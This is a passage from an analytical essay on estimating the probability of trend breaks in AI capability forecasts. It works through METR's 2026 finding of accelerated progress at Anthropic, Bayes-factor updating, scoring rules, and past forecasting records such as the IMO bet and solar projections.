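| Adding up known causes | 30% | The break as defined, using the judgements below |
| Pesaran and colleagues' method, with a vague prior | 46% | Any break, counting from April 2024 |

The highest figure is 460 times the lowest. Much of the gap exists because the methods measure different events, and a jump worth a century of progress is far rarer than a doubled slope. The choice of clock also matters, as the two rows for AI Impacts' count show. At the high end, the formulas of Gott and of Pesaran and colleagues assume from the start that breaks are common, and 2.7 years of AI data can't do much to correct that assumption.

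The 30% figure comes from multiplying the chance that each cause acts within the year by the chance that it then doubles or halves the slope. The inputs are invented, but they follow the evidence above.

| Cause | Chance it acts | Chance of a break if it does | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research further | 40% | 35% | 14% | |
| Compute growth slows sharply | 10% | 30% | | 3% |
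| Gains from reinforcement learning fade | 25% | 20% | | 5% |
| Developers deliberately slow down | 10% | 40% | | 4% |
| Anything else | | | 2% | 2% |
| Total | | | 16% | 14% |

A compute slowdown gets a low probability because OpenAI's projections show none until about 2028. If the boost from reinforcement learning disappeared completely, the slope might return to its level before 2024. That would count as a break under Epoch AI's later estimate of that level, 6 points a year, but not under its earlier estimate of 8. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them needs to add the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. These calculations ignore overlaps, such as a compute shortage that arrives just as AI speeds up research.

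Several rows of the first table don't belong in the final estimate. The counts of century-sized jumps measure a different event, and the method of Pesaran and colleagues has the same vague starting point as Gott's formula. The remaining rows give 0.25%, 8%, 27% and 30%.

Their ordinary average is 16%. The other common method converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages those, and converts the result back. This gives 7%, because extreme probabilities have far more influence on an average of log-odds. If Grace's count had been 0.025%, the ordinary average would still be 16%, but the log-odds average would fall to 4%. A method that gave zero would make the log-odds average zero, whatever the others gave. Without Grace's count, the two averages are 22% and 19%, so most of the gap between 16% and 7% comes from that one number.

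Averaging log-odds makes sense when an extreme probability reflects strong evidence, such as when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Here the extreme figure comes from a quick look at the histories of things like ships and superconductors, with a guess about how long those histories are. The ordinary average suits this case better because it treats the methods as rival accounts, each equally likely to be the right one, as a mixture forecast does with its components.

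The weight on a break is then 16%, and the causes suggest splitting it about evenly between faster and slower growth. A mixture with slopes of 14 points a year for the trend, 28 for a faster break and 7 for a slower one gives about a 7% chance of gaining at least 25 points in the year, compared with 1% if the trend can't break. The chance of gaining 5 points or less rises from 3% to 5%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of a break because the mixture, like the earlier one, applies the new slope from the first day.

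A single number doesn't show how much the forecast depends on these choices, so the forecaster should also report the results of changing them. The table gives the chance of gaining at least 25 points.

| Break weight | A quarter of it on faster | Half on faster | Three quarters on faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (average of log-odds) | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 16% (average of probabilities) | 4% | 7% | 10% |
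| 30% (known causes alone) | 6% | 12% | 17% |

Raising the split from a quarter to three quarters multiplies the chance by two to three, and raising the break weight from its lowest value to its highest multiplies it by three to four. Someone who doubts the 16% can therefore learn almost as much by asking which way the trend would break as by questioning the total break weight.

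## Revising the weight when a break seems to have happened

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Forecasters who had thought such a speed-up unlikely had to decide how much to raise its probability without seeing most of the evidence.

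### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company shared test results for unreleased models and data from its training runs, and that METR could ask researchers what the numbers meant. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, but it could still place them on a timeline using the day each became available to most employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

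Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the items that Anthropic redacted. Publishing them might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

The remaining evidence is mostly scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa notes that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, when it changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

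METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on the redacted evidence. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is even less certain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It also said its estimate might be too high, because Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks and the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

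Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself. In a public document in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both estimates depend on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be.

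### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecast

Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to estimate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A 1.9-fold speed-up gives about that figure if AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%.

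Lifland and colleagues revised the forecast partly by filtering the model's output. The model draws values for its parameters from probability distributions and simulates the future that follows from each draw. They kept only the simulated trajectories that matched the speed-up inferred from METR's report and took the new forecast from those. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, because parameter values that often produce a match get more weight.

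They were mainly forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The median date was February 2027 when the only condition was a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Adding the condition of a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical trajectory that met the first condition. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

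All things considered, they all now expected this AI in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Filtering can't recover a future that the model never produces. If no trajectory had reached 1.7 by November 2026, none would have been left to forecast from, much as a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. With a probability below 4%, only a small share of trajectories remain. If 4% of 1,000 simulations match, a probability of 50% estimated from the remaining 40 has a standard error of 8 percentage points. If a second condition removes nine out of ten of those, the same estimate from the last four has a standard error of 25 points.

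Running more simulations solves that problem, but the result still depends on the tails of the original distributions, because the filter keeps only extreme outcomes and nearly all of those come from unusual combinations of parameters. Forecasters seldom have good reasons for the exact shape of a tail. In the earlier comparison of priors for the ECI's slope, a normal and a half-Cauchy distribution gave the same probability of a change above 10 points a year, but their probabilities of a change above 20 differed almost 300-fold.

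The parameter values that pass the filter also depend on the model's account of how AI speeds up research. If that account is wrong, the filter will select the values that best match the data, but they will match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but reached no strong conclusions.

Conditioning on a speed-up of 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Jeffrey's rule avoids this by weighting the forecast for each possible speed-up by that speed-up's probability. Suppose that a forecaster's filtered runs give some milestone a 90% chance by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is 1.7, and that other runs give it a 30% chance if the speed-up is only 1.2. A forecaster who is 56% sure of the higher figure should then forecast 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 30%, or about 64%. These percentages are invented, but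 they show how treating the estimate as certain can inflate a forecast, in this case from 64% to 90%.

### How far one report should move the probability

The odds of a break after seeing the evidence are the prior odds times the Bayes factor. A prior probability of 4% is odds of 0.042. A Bayes factor of 10 raises the odds to 0.42, or a probability of 29%, and a factor of 30 raises them to 1.25, or 56%. With a prior of 0.1%, even a factor of 30 raises the probability to only 3%.

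| Probability before | Bayes factor 2.5 | Bayes factor 10 | Bayes factor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| 4% | 9% | 29% | 56% |
| 8% | 18% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 38% | 71% | 88% |

The 8% row uses the weight that the earlier example gave to a faster slope, which was half of its 16% weight on a break. Someone who had started with that 8% a year before METR's report would now consider a break more likely than not if the Bayes factor was 30, but not if it was 10.

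The published figures give a rough idea of the right factor. Suppose the estimates from METR's different analyses, 1.1 to 2.9, form a 95% interval on a natural-log scale. The standard deviation is then about 0.25, and "no change" (a ratio of 1) is 2.6 standard deviations below the main estimate of 1.9. That makes the estimate about 29 times as probable if progress sped up 1.9-fold as if it didn't speed up.

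This overstates the evidence for a break because it uses a speed-up chosen after seeing the data. If the speed-up could have been anything from 1.3 to 3, the Bayes factor falls to about 19. METR's narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would give a factor in the thousands, but it doesn't account for the choice between analyses that fit about equally well.

The same calculation for models from all developers, using METR's estimate of 1.4, gives a Bayes factor of at most 2.5. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the whole field did. Any company can set the ECI frontier, so someone forecasting it should use values closer to those in the first column of the table than to those in the last.

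METR saw more than it published, so its conclusion is evidence in its own right. The forecaster can estimate how often METR would conclude "about twice" if there had been a real doubling and if there hadn't. If those rates are 90% and 3%, the Bayes factor is 30. If the second rate is 9% instead, the factor is 10. These rates are guesses, and redaction makes them harder to estimate because outsiders can't check the redacted evidence for mistakes.

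METR already took the AECI scores into account in reaching its conclusion, so multiplying a Bayes factor for the scores by another for the conclusion would count the scores twice. METR's report was the largest single source for the AI Futures Project's revision, so that revision isn't separate confirmation.

People with different expectations reacted differently to the report. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and updated only slightly. By his account, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz suggests that a large update now means the earlier estimate was a mistake. It may have been, but one outcome can't establish that, because events to which an accurate forecaster gives a 4% chance should still happen about once in 25 times.

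### The reasoning-model speed-up, arriving late

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic went through the same change as OpenAI, only later. nostalgebraist proposed this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report came out. The ECI frontier's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI's tests favoured a real change in slope. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no speed-up that year.

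Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without internal data. The data are sparse, but each company's scores seem to follow a fairly straight line before its break and a steeper one after it. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so it was still slightly faster after both and took over the frontier. In nostalgebraist's account, each company's rate of improvement doubled once, rather than the frontier's rate doubling twice.

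Nobody attributed the 2024 break to AI agents that help with research, because those agents weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist asks why the second break needs a different cause from the 2024 one, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both.

This account fits the all-developer estimate of 1.4 well. If the lead passed from one fast-improving company to another that was slightly faster, the frontier would speed up less than Anthropic did. METR's report also partly supports the account, since METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend, so the delay must have come from the time the company took to scale up the method.

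If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should stay on their new trend line, and companies that have already had their speed-up should continue at their present pace. A further rise in Anthropic's slope, or a second doubling at OpenAI without a new training method, would count heavily against this explanation.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that gains from reinforcement learning would slow once it took up a sizable share of training compute. If Anthropic started later, it should also reach that point later. Its slope might then fall back, in which case extrapolating the new line would overestimate its progress.

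### A jump, a new slope or both

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored 5.8 AECI points above Anthropic's trend line for its previous models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year. A straight line drawn across such a jump looks too steep. One year of ordinary growth plus the jump comes to 19.4 points, about 1.4 times the old yearly gain, even though the slope on either side of the jump hasn't changed.

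*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump could be temporary. Mythos Preview was apparently in a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so its training compute may have been above trend. If so, later models would improve more slowly as compute returned to its usual growth. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line, which also suggests that size contributed to the jump.

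Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump. But unreleased models kept scoring higher after Mythos, which weakens that argument. Including the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with several trend lines. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the slope before, or 1.69 times when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research. Both fits show a substantial acceleration, but less than METR's 1.9.

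dprkay also shows how much depends on which models are in the chart. Two pairs of entries seem to be versions of the same underlying models, 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress on METR's new trend. With the Mythos models left out, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for Mythos models. Those two lines would soon cross, so at least one of them can't last. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up, partly by learning from the outputs of Mythos.

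dprkay points out that the wording of METR's finding on compute leaves some room for the idea that Anthropic just trained a bigger model, even though the finding seems to rule it out. METR was confident that compute hadn't started to grow faster, which could mean that compute didn't cause the *slope* but still allows for one unusually large model. Todd had seen the same possibility in the spring, when Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor.

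The jump explanation makes the clearest prediction, which is that scores should stay above the old line but rise at the old rate. Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, and Anthropic's unreleased models in METR's data mostly meet that test. It is now hard to defend a jump as the whole explanation, but one could still account for part of the apparent change in slope.

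### Benchmark scores and work inside other companies

Naam doubts that the scores measure what forecasters want to know. Naam estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 should have been able to do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models those companies used. When Naam compared matched models, the ratios were only 33 and 41.

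Naam's explanation is that benchmarks select for tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while most real work is messier. A company's AECI scores can therefore start rising faster without its models becoming useful any faster. METR limits its own conclusion to well-specified tasks.

Naam found that OpenAI's internal task lengths fell further behind the extrapolations between June and October, which matters more for judging a trend break than the size of the gap. Four months is a short record, though, and the work people give to AI changes over time. If staff respond to a better model by giving it harder and vaguer tasks, its success rate may hardly rise even as it becomes more useful. Naam also had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing any.

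If benchmark scores are diverging from performance on real work, AECI should keep rising steeply while task lengths inside companies grow slowly. Both results could then be accurate for what they measure. A forecaster of the ECI would have no reason to lower the weight on a break, but someone forecasting jobs or research output would.

Other companies' scores could also help show whether AI assistance is causing the acceleration. If it is, a company's progress should speed up once its tools are as good as Anthropic's. If a company with tools that good stays on its previous trend for another year, the case for AI as the general cause will be much weaker.

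### Did AI cause it?

If AI doubled the pace of overall progress by speeding up researchers, it must have sped them up by far more than a factor of two, which gives a way to test the causal claim. Cotra calculates how much more. Overall capability depends on training compute and better methods, so if training compute isn't growing faster, researchers must find better methods about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so AI must make researchers' labour four to nine times as productive.

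Even that may not be enough. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic would need a tenfold gain by now.

Staff polls gave a similar number. In October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but these were emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but others at METR disagreed.

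An exact doubling of labour would not be enough, because on Cotra's assumptions it makes better methods arrive 1.4 times as fast, which speeds up overall progress by only 20% to 30%. Kwa's figure is a minimum and dates from before the latest models, so it is consistent with a tenfold gain but falls far short of establishing one. In the spring, Todd reported Greenblatt's estimate that AI was making labour only 1.6 times as productive. Either that estimate was too low, AI's contribution grew extremely fast, or other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

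Hiring is one possible explanation for the apparent break. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, by dprkay's count, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Some forecasters had said in advance how a large gain in labour productivity would change their views. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* appeared after Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Its author thought the figure was very unlikely to be right, but promised to shorten their timelines radically if it was. Such a commitment is useful because it fixes the size of the update before anyone knows what the evidence will show.

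### Will it last?

A straight line since late 2025 isn't enough to identify the cause of the apparent break. nostalgebraist's explanation predicts a straight line, but so does Cotra's if AI's growing help only just makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The two explanations differ more in what they predict for the future.

| Explanation | Anthropic's AECI gain over the next year | Other companies |
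|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump | About 15 points | No change |
| A jump and a steeper slope | About 25 points | No clear prediction |
| Reasoning training arriving late | About 29 points, less if the gains run out | Those that have already sped up keep their pace |
| AI speeding up research | 29 points or more, if its help keeps growing | They speed up once their tools are as good |

The 29 points are dprkay's reading of METR's new trend from the chart, and the 15 is 29 divided by 1.9. Suppose AECI strays from its trend about as much as the ECI-like score in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points after six months and 6.1 after a year. After six months, a score exactly on the faster line would then be about 6 times as probable under the faster slope as under the old one. After a year, it would be about 14 times as probable.

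Those Bayes factors are large enough to show fairly soon whether the faster pace is lasting. Telling a steady fast pace from a compounding one will take much longer. If AI's growing help would raise next year's gain from 29 points to 36, a gain of 36 would be only about twice as probable under compounding growth as under steady growth. Worse measurements would make both comparisons less conclusive. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A measurement error of 5 points would cut the Bayes factor of 14 to about 5.

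Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. He updated strongly towards early automation because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He updated moderately towards continued acceleration, which depends on a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

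If AI caused the speed-up METR found, the first link is strong. The second must also be stronger than some economists thought, because a shortage of compute for experiments didn't prevent a doubling, though it could still prevent one later. If AI didn't cause the speed-up, the same research effort must have produced more progress than Davidson had expected, so the third link is stronger. So someone who accepts the acceleration but doesn't think AI caused it still has some reason to expect a stronger loop in future.

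Forecasting whether a speed-up will last, and whether AI will be its main cause, requires multiplying probabilities. Suppose a forecaster starts with a prior of 8% that Anthropic's progress sped up, and a Bayes factor of 30 raises it to 72%. If a real speed-up has a 70% chance of lasting through the next year, the probability of a faster slope during that year is about 50%. If AI is the main cause in 60% of the cases where it lasts, the probability of a lasting, mainly AI-driven speed-up is about 30%. The 70% and 60% are invented, but using 72% for all three claims would overstate the last two.

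The size of the break must also match the measure being forecast. If there is a 50% chance that the ECI frontier rises at 14 points a year and a 50% chance that it keeps rising at 20, which is 14 multiplied by the all-developer factor of 1.4, the chance of gaining at least 25 points in a year is about 8%. Replacing the all-developer factor with Anthropic's doubling would raise the faster rate to 28 points a year and the chance to 37%.

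## Checking the weights against past forecasts

A forecaster who applies the all-developer factor gives an 8% chance to a gain of at least 25 ECI points in a year, and one who applies Anthropic's doubling gives it 37%. Next year's result will favour one of them, but it can't show that either number was right, so judging a break weight takes a record of many forecasts.

### Counting the misses

The simplest check is to count how often results fall outside the stated bands. Over 20 independent forecasts, about two results should fall outside accurate 90% bands. Five or more would do so only 4% of the time, so five misses suggest that the bands are too narrow. Bands that are too wide are harder to detect. Accurate 90% bands contain all 20 results 12% of the time, so even a record with no misses is only weak evidence that the forecaster was too cautious.

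The direction of the misses also matters. Misses on both sides of the band suggest that the forecaster underestimated ordinary error or gave too little weight to breaks in general. If nearly all the misses are above the band, either the slope was too low or accelerations got too small a share of the break weight. Timing can help distinguish these two causes. A slope that was always too low produces errors that grow steadily the further ahead the forecast looks, while an unexpected break produces a run of good forecasts followed by a run of bad ones.

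Bands can pass this test and still be useless. A forecaster could give the ECI frontier a 90% band from 0 to 1,000 in nine forecasts out of ten, and a band that is sure to miss in the tenth, and be right exactly 90% of the time. A proper scoring rule discourages this, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

### Scoring an outcome that had a low weight

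The logarithmic score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers a whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here *y* is the actual value, F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of *z* or less, and the bracket is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the error.

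The earlier ECI mixture puts 84% on the trend of 14 points a year, 8% on a slope of 28 and 8% on a slope of 7. It gives a 6.7% chance of gaining at least 25 points, compared with 1.0% for a forecaster who considers only the trend. The table shows how both forecasts score after a gain of 14 points and after a gain of 28. The logarithmic and Brier scores are for whether the gain reaches 25 points. The logarithmic score has its sign reversed, so lower is better for every score in the table.

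| Score | Gain of 14, trend only | Gain of 14, mixture | Gain of 28, trend only | Gain of 28, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.07 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Brier | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| CRPS | 1.1 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |

Under the logarithmic score, the mixture gains 1.9 over the trend-only forecast in the surprising year and loses 0.06 in each ordinary year. One surprise therefore offsets the losses from about 32 ordinary years, or about 25 under the Brier score. So the extra weight on a break improves the average score if surprises like this one happen more often than about once every 25 to 30 years, but a record of three or four years is too short to show whether they do.

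The CRPS separates the two forecasters less clearly after the surprise, because the mixture still had most of its probability far below 28. The advantage of the CRPS is that it measures how far the tails extend. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance to a gain above 25 points, but one spreads that 10% evenly between 25 and 35 and the other spreads it evenly between 25 and 1,000. If the gain is 14, both get a Brier score of 0.01, but the tail above 25 adds 0.03 points to the first forecaster's CRPS and about 3.3 to the second's.

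### AI forecasts since 2022

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel.

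| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
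| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected higher scores than most did on both benchmarks, but the forecasts were still far too low. The results for the other three forecasts that Todd scored, including one of 6 hours for the time horizon, fell within the stated intervals. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five 26% of the time, so two misses are weak evidence of poor calibration. Both misses were also on mathematics and programming problems that computers can check, and the same improvements in AI probably caused both.

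Todd's explanation is more useful than the count. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the old one, which amounts to giving a return to the old slope roughly even odds. Cotra's median forecast for time horizons, made a year later, was also too close to the old trend. Todd also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal steps, although going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark can be as easy as going from 2% to 4%.

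Forecasts about mathematics were worse. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

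Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research, slightly too high on one programming benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. Their largest miss was on the combined revenue of three AI companies, which they expected to be $16 billion but was $30.4 billion.

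Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average, 77% of these intervals contained the result across seven questions, ranging from 58% for revenue to 87% for the programming benchmark. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals for a question were tested against the same result, which leaves seven tests rather than several hundred. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%, an apparent break in the trend. The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

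The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. For example, the scenario had a programming benchmark reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Revenue was again an exception and grew slightly faster than in the scenario. A forecaster who copied the scenario's weights on trend breaks would have given acceleration too much weight in 2025, while Todd was giving it too little.

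An older and broader record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, and giving more weight to acceleration across the board wouldn't have fixed their forecasts.

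Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. These results support starting from the trend line, though the institute points out that many questions favored such rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

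### The Olympiad bet

In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress would be smooth or abrupt, and looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They chose whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary school students, at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

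Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to settle their bet in "epistemic credit", which works like the logarithmic score in base 2. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if none did.

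In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. There had been some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano, quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred the stricter version, which required the AI to exist before the contest. The July result appears to meet either deadline.

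Yudkowsky therefore came out ahead, but both had considered the event unlikely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the same event 2.3% and experts gave it 8.6%. Christiano had also raised his estimate during the discussion, from below 4% to 8%, after he looked at old problems and medal thresholds. Some years have several easy problems, and an AI would get four attempts. One commenter thought a gold should raise Yudkowsky's relative weight by only about 5%, since neither man had studied the question much. Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable.

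The result is also weak evidence about trend breaks. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about this level. In May, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a "medium-hard" problem from the American olympiad. OpenAI's model failed on the one problem that Epoch AI calls "brutal", so Christiano's separate forecast of less than 4% for solving the hardest problem seems to have held up. An event that forecasters thought very unlikely in 2022 can still be close to the trend when it happens. Their low probability may then have come from a poor estimate of the trend's slope, even if they gave the right weight to a trend break.

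### Solar power and birth rates

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters repeatedly expecting a trend to flatten. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the International Energy Agency (IEA) raised the starting point of its central scenario each year to match the latest installations, but still projected roughly constant installations from there.

According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the IEA's central scenario that year had yearly solar installations declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035. In 2025, the world installed 634 gigawatts, seven times as much. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* stresses that the agency publishes scenarios, but companies that did make forecasts also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that BloombergNEF, a research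 firm, predicted in 2019 that 124 to 157 gigawatts would be installed in 2021. It later raised the range to 160 to 209.

A study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar were much too low. An assumption of slow change suited total demand but not solar, which grew quickly.

Then the solar trend did break. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA now expects 547 gigawatts of new solar power in 2026, a fall of 14% and the first in over a decade. The main cause is a reform in China that makes solar producers sell on the open market at much lower prices. BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, down from its forecast of 649 as recently as August. Both expect growth to resume in 2027, but more slowly than in recent years.

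The solar record shows why a forecaster should use a trend's whole history to judge the probability given to a break. Suppose installations grew for 11 years and fell in the twelfth, and three people each gave the same chance of a fall every year.

| Chance of a fall each year | Logarithmic score, 11 years of growth | Year of the fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| 10% | −1.2 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
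| 50% | −7.6 | −0.7 | −8.3 |

Although the person who gave 50% was the least surprised in 2026, their overall record is the worst by far. The person who gave 1% had the best record until the last year. The best constant probability would have been one in twelve, or about 8%, but nobody could have calculated that before the fall.

Birth rates are a similar case, except that the trend is downward. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows United Nations projections for countries whose birth rates were falling steadily. Each new projection had the decline slowing soon, but the decline continued. It may have stopped in South Korea last year, but rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. Because the essay is a list of failed forecasts, it can't show how often people expect a flattening too early.

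### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

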